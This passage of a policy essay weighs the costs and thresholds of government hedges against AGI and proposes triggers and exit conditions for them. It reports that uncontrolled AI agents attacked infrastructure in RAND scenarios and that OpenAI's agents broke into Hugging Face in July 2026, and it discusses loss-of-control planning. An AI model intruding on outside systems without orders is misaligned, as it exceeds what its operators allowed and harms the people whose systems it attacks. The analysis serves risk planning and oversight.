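A request for $10 billion to prepare for AGI competes with requests to address other dangers. In the decade after September 11, the United States increased its spending on domestic security by a total of more than $1 trillion. In an abstract reproduced by Schneier on Security's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), Mueller and Stewart criticize officials for focusing on worst cases and adding probabilities they should have multiplied. For example, if a plot needs three independent steps that each have a 10 percent chance of success, its chance of success is 0.1 percent, not the 30 percent that adding would give. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) adds that officials must consider what else the money could buy.

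A measure that competes with many others for funding therefore has to do better than break even. At a 10 percent probability of AGI, the hedge costs $10 billion and has expected benefits of $20 billion. If a ministry could spend its whole budget on measures that return three dollars for every dollar, it should not buy the hedge until the probability reaches 15 percent. One way to meet this higher standard is to look for measures that help against several dangers. Backup controls for the power grid would be useful after a storm, a Chinese cyberattack or an attack by an AI system, so the risk from AGI would have to justify only part of their cost.

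A second objection is that people can justify anything by imagining a large enough loss. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that a Pakistani nuclear scientist had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reports Cheney's view that if there was even a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This became known as the one percent doctrine. At a probability of 1 percent, the reorganization in the table has an expected benefit of $5 billion and costs $300 billion. If officials treat 1 percent as certainty, the expected benefit appears to be $500 billion, which is more than the cost.

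Nobody could apply this rule to every threat, and Washington Monthly (2006) pointed out that the Bush administration hadn't. Officials who choose which threats it applies to can use it to justify whatever they already wanted to do. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's reply that the doctrine leaves out the costs and new dangers a response creates. Waldron's example is the invasion of Iraq. The United States acted on the chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and the war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

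The same problem can arise without Cheney's rule. If AGI could do a thousand times as much damage as the table assumes, the threshold for the reorganization falls to 0.06 percent. Some researchers think AGI could cause human extinction, so officials can't reject a damage estimate just because it is enormous. But they also have to consider whether their own response could lead to something equally terrible. Suppose a crash program to build AGI would cut the chance that a rival gains permanent dominance from 2 percent to 1 percent, but would add 1.5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the program does more harm than good, no matter how bad they are. Its supporters also have to show that it would work, because even an enormous potential loss doesn't justify a program that does nothing to prevent it.

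Hedges can also grow into programs. In February 1983 the Joint Chiefs endorsed only exploring missile defense, but within six weeks Reagan had announced a far more ambitious goal. If the $10 billion hedge had a one in four chance of becoming the $300 billion reorganization whatever the evidence showed, its expected cost would be $82.5 billion and it would avert 27.5 percent of the loss on average. Its threshold would rise from 5 percent to 30 percent.

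The best protection is to decide in advance what would end the hedge, before it has contractors and staff to defend it. Nitze's test similarly set conditions for deploying missile defense. Danzig's advice to buy more equipment for short-term use would help too, since supporters would have to argue for each replacement. But a fixed end date can stop a hedge that still makes sense, so reviewers should ask whether the probability of AGI has fallen below the threshold.

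### RAND's crisis exercises and the "rideout" strategy

RAND has looked for useful measures by presenting people with invented AI crises. In its Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 participants spend two hours advising the president, usually as senior members of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. A cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

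Before they learned this, participants gave very different advice depending on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so participants wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. Many thought the government would need help from AI laboratories to analyze the models involved. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this view, because OpenAI itself identified its agents as the attackers.

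Participants also looked for steps they could take regardless of who was responsible. They wanted to protect critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers the attacker might have taken over, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the second scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed the threshold and asks for government support. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach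 an understanding with China.

These exercises provide no evidence of how likely such crises are, because RAND chose the scenarios. Analysts, rather than current or former officials, filled about two-thirds of the 50 places in the cyberattack exercises. *The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns of the dangers of using fictional scenarios to predict what AI will do. The most useful results are probably the steps participants wanted regardless of who was to blame, since those depend least on the details of the scenario.

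In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026; Karl Mueller of RAND, not John Mueller) propose a similar strategy. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The best-known example is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so the other side had little to gain by attacking first.

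For AI, the recommended strategy is to make the American AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for putting resilience and risk management at the center of AI strategy.

This approach suits a ministry that distrusts forecasts, because resilience is useful whether AGI comes soon, late or never. But nobody knows the value of *e* in the formula. Submarines survive because oceans are large and hard to search, and both superpowers understood this. It is much harder to say which defenses would hold against an AI that finds flaws in software better than the people who wrote it.

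### Indicators, measures and exits

A ministry could connect evidence to action by writing down what would trigger each measure and what would end it. The table shows one possible version. Its numbers are judgment calls, and it is important to choose them before the results arrive.

| Indicator | Trigger | Measure | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluations | A model completes half of a set of secret, month-long staff tasks without help | Expand government testing; write plans for loss of control and for a rival's breakthrough | The next two generations of models do no better, or the results fail to carry over to military exercises |
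| Unaided research work | Outside experts accept five of ten AI research projects without knowing that an AI did them | Review every weapons program that is ten or more years from delivery | Fewer than two of ten pass a year later, with new questions |
| Real incidents | AI agents break into outside systems without orders, and the victim finds out before their operator stops them | Build backup controls for power, water and military communications; create a team to trace AI attacks | Two years without such an incident, while companies run at least as many agents |
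| Rivals' conduct | A rival moves chips, electricity and leading researchers from companies into a secret state project | Collect more intelligence; set up a crisis hotline; protect nuclear command systems | Two years of intelligence show that the resources have returned to commercial use |

Results from government testers who keep their tasks secret would be more independent evidence than a company's own figures. Such testing is also cheap enough that most officials could support it now. In 2025, Mitre gave the Senate two examples of contingencies: a loss of control over AI, and a Chinese lead that takes Washington by surprise.

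Either result of the research test would be informative. Suppose an official who starts at 10 percent thinks an AI has a 60 percent chance of passing within a year if AGI is near and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. A pass is then four times as likely if AGI is near, so it should raise his estimate to about 31 percent. A failure should lower it to about 5 percent, the threshold for the hedge. When Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar in July 2026, the original researchers rejected both AI projects.

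The attack on Hugging Face probably met the trigger for incidents, since Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. By this standard, the Pentagon should already be paying for backup controls and a team to trace attacks. The exit condition includes the number of agents because a year could have few incidents only because companies ran fewer agents, so companies would have to report how many they use.

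A rival's actions are better evidence than its speeches because actions require resources. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. But secrecy can be misleading evidence, and one country's preparations can provoke its rivals. The Soviets, for example, sped up work on a nuclear-powered bomber after an American test flight in 1955. The measures for responding to rivals' conduct therefore include setting up a hotline but not joining a race.

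If one powerful new model sets off the first two triggers in the same month, a ministry should treat them mostly as a single piece of evidence. None of the four triggers alone would justify the $300 billion reorganization for an official who starts at 10 percent. With a ratio of 4 from the research test, he would still need separate evidence with a ratio of about 3.4, such as proof that a rival started a secret project before the model appeared.
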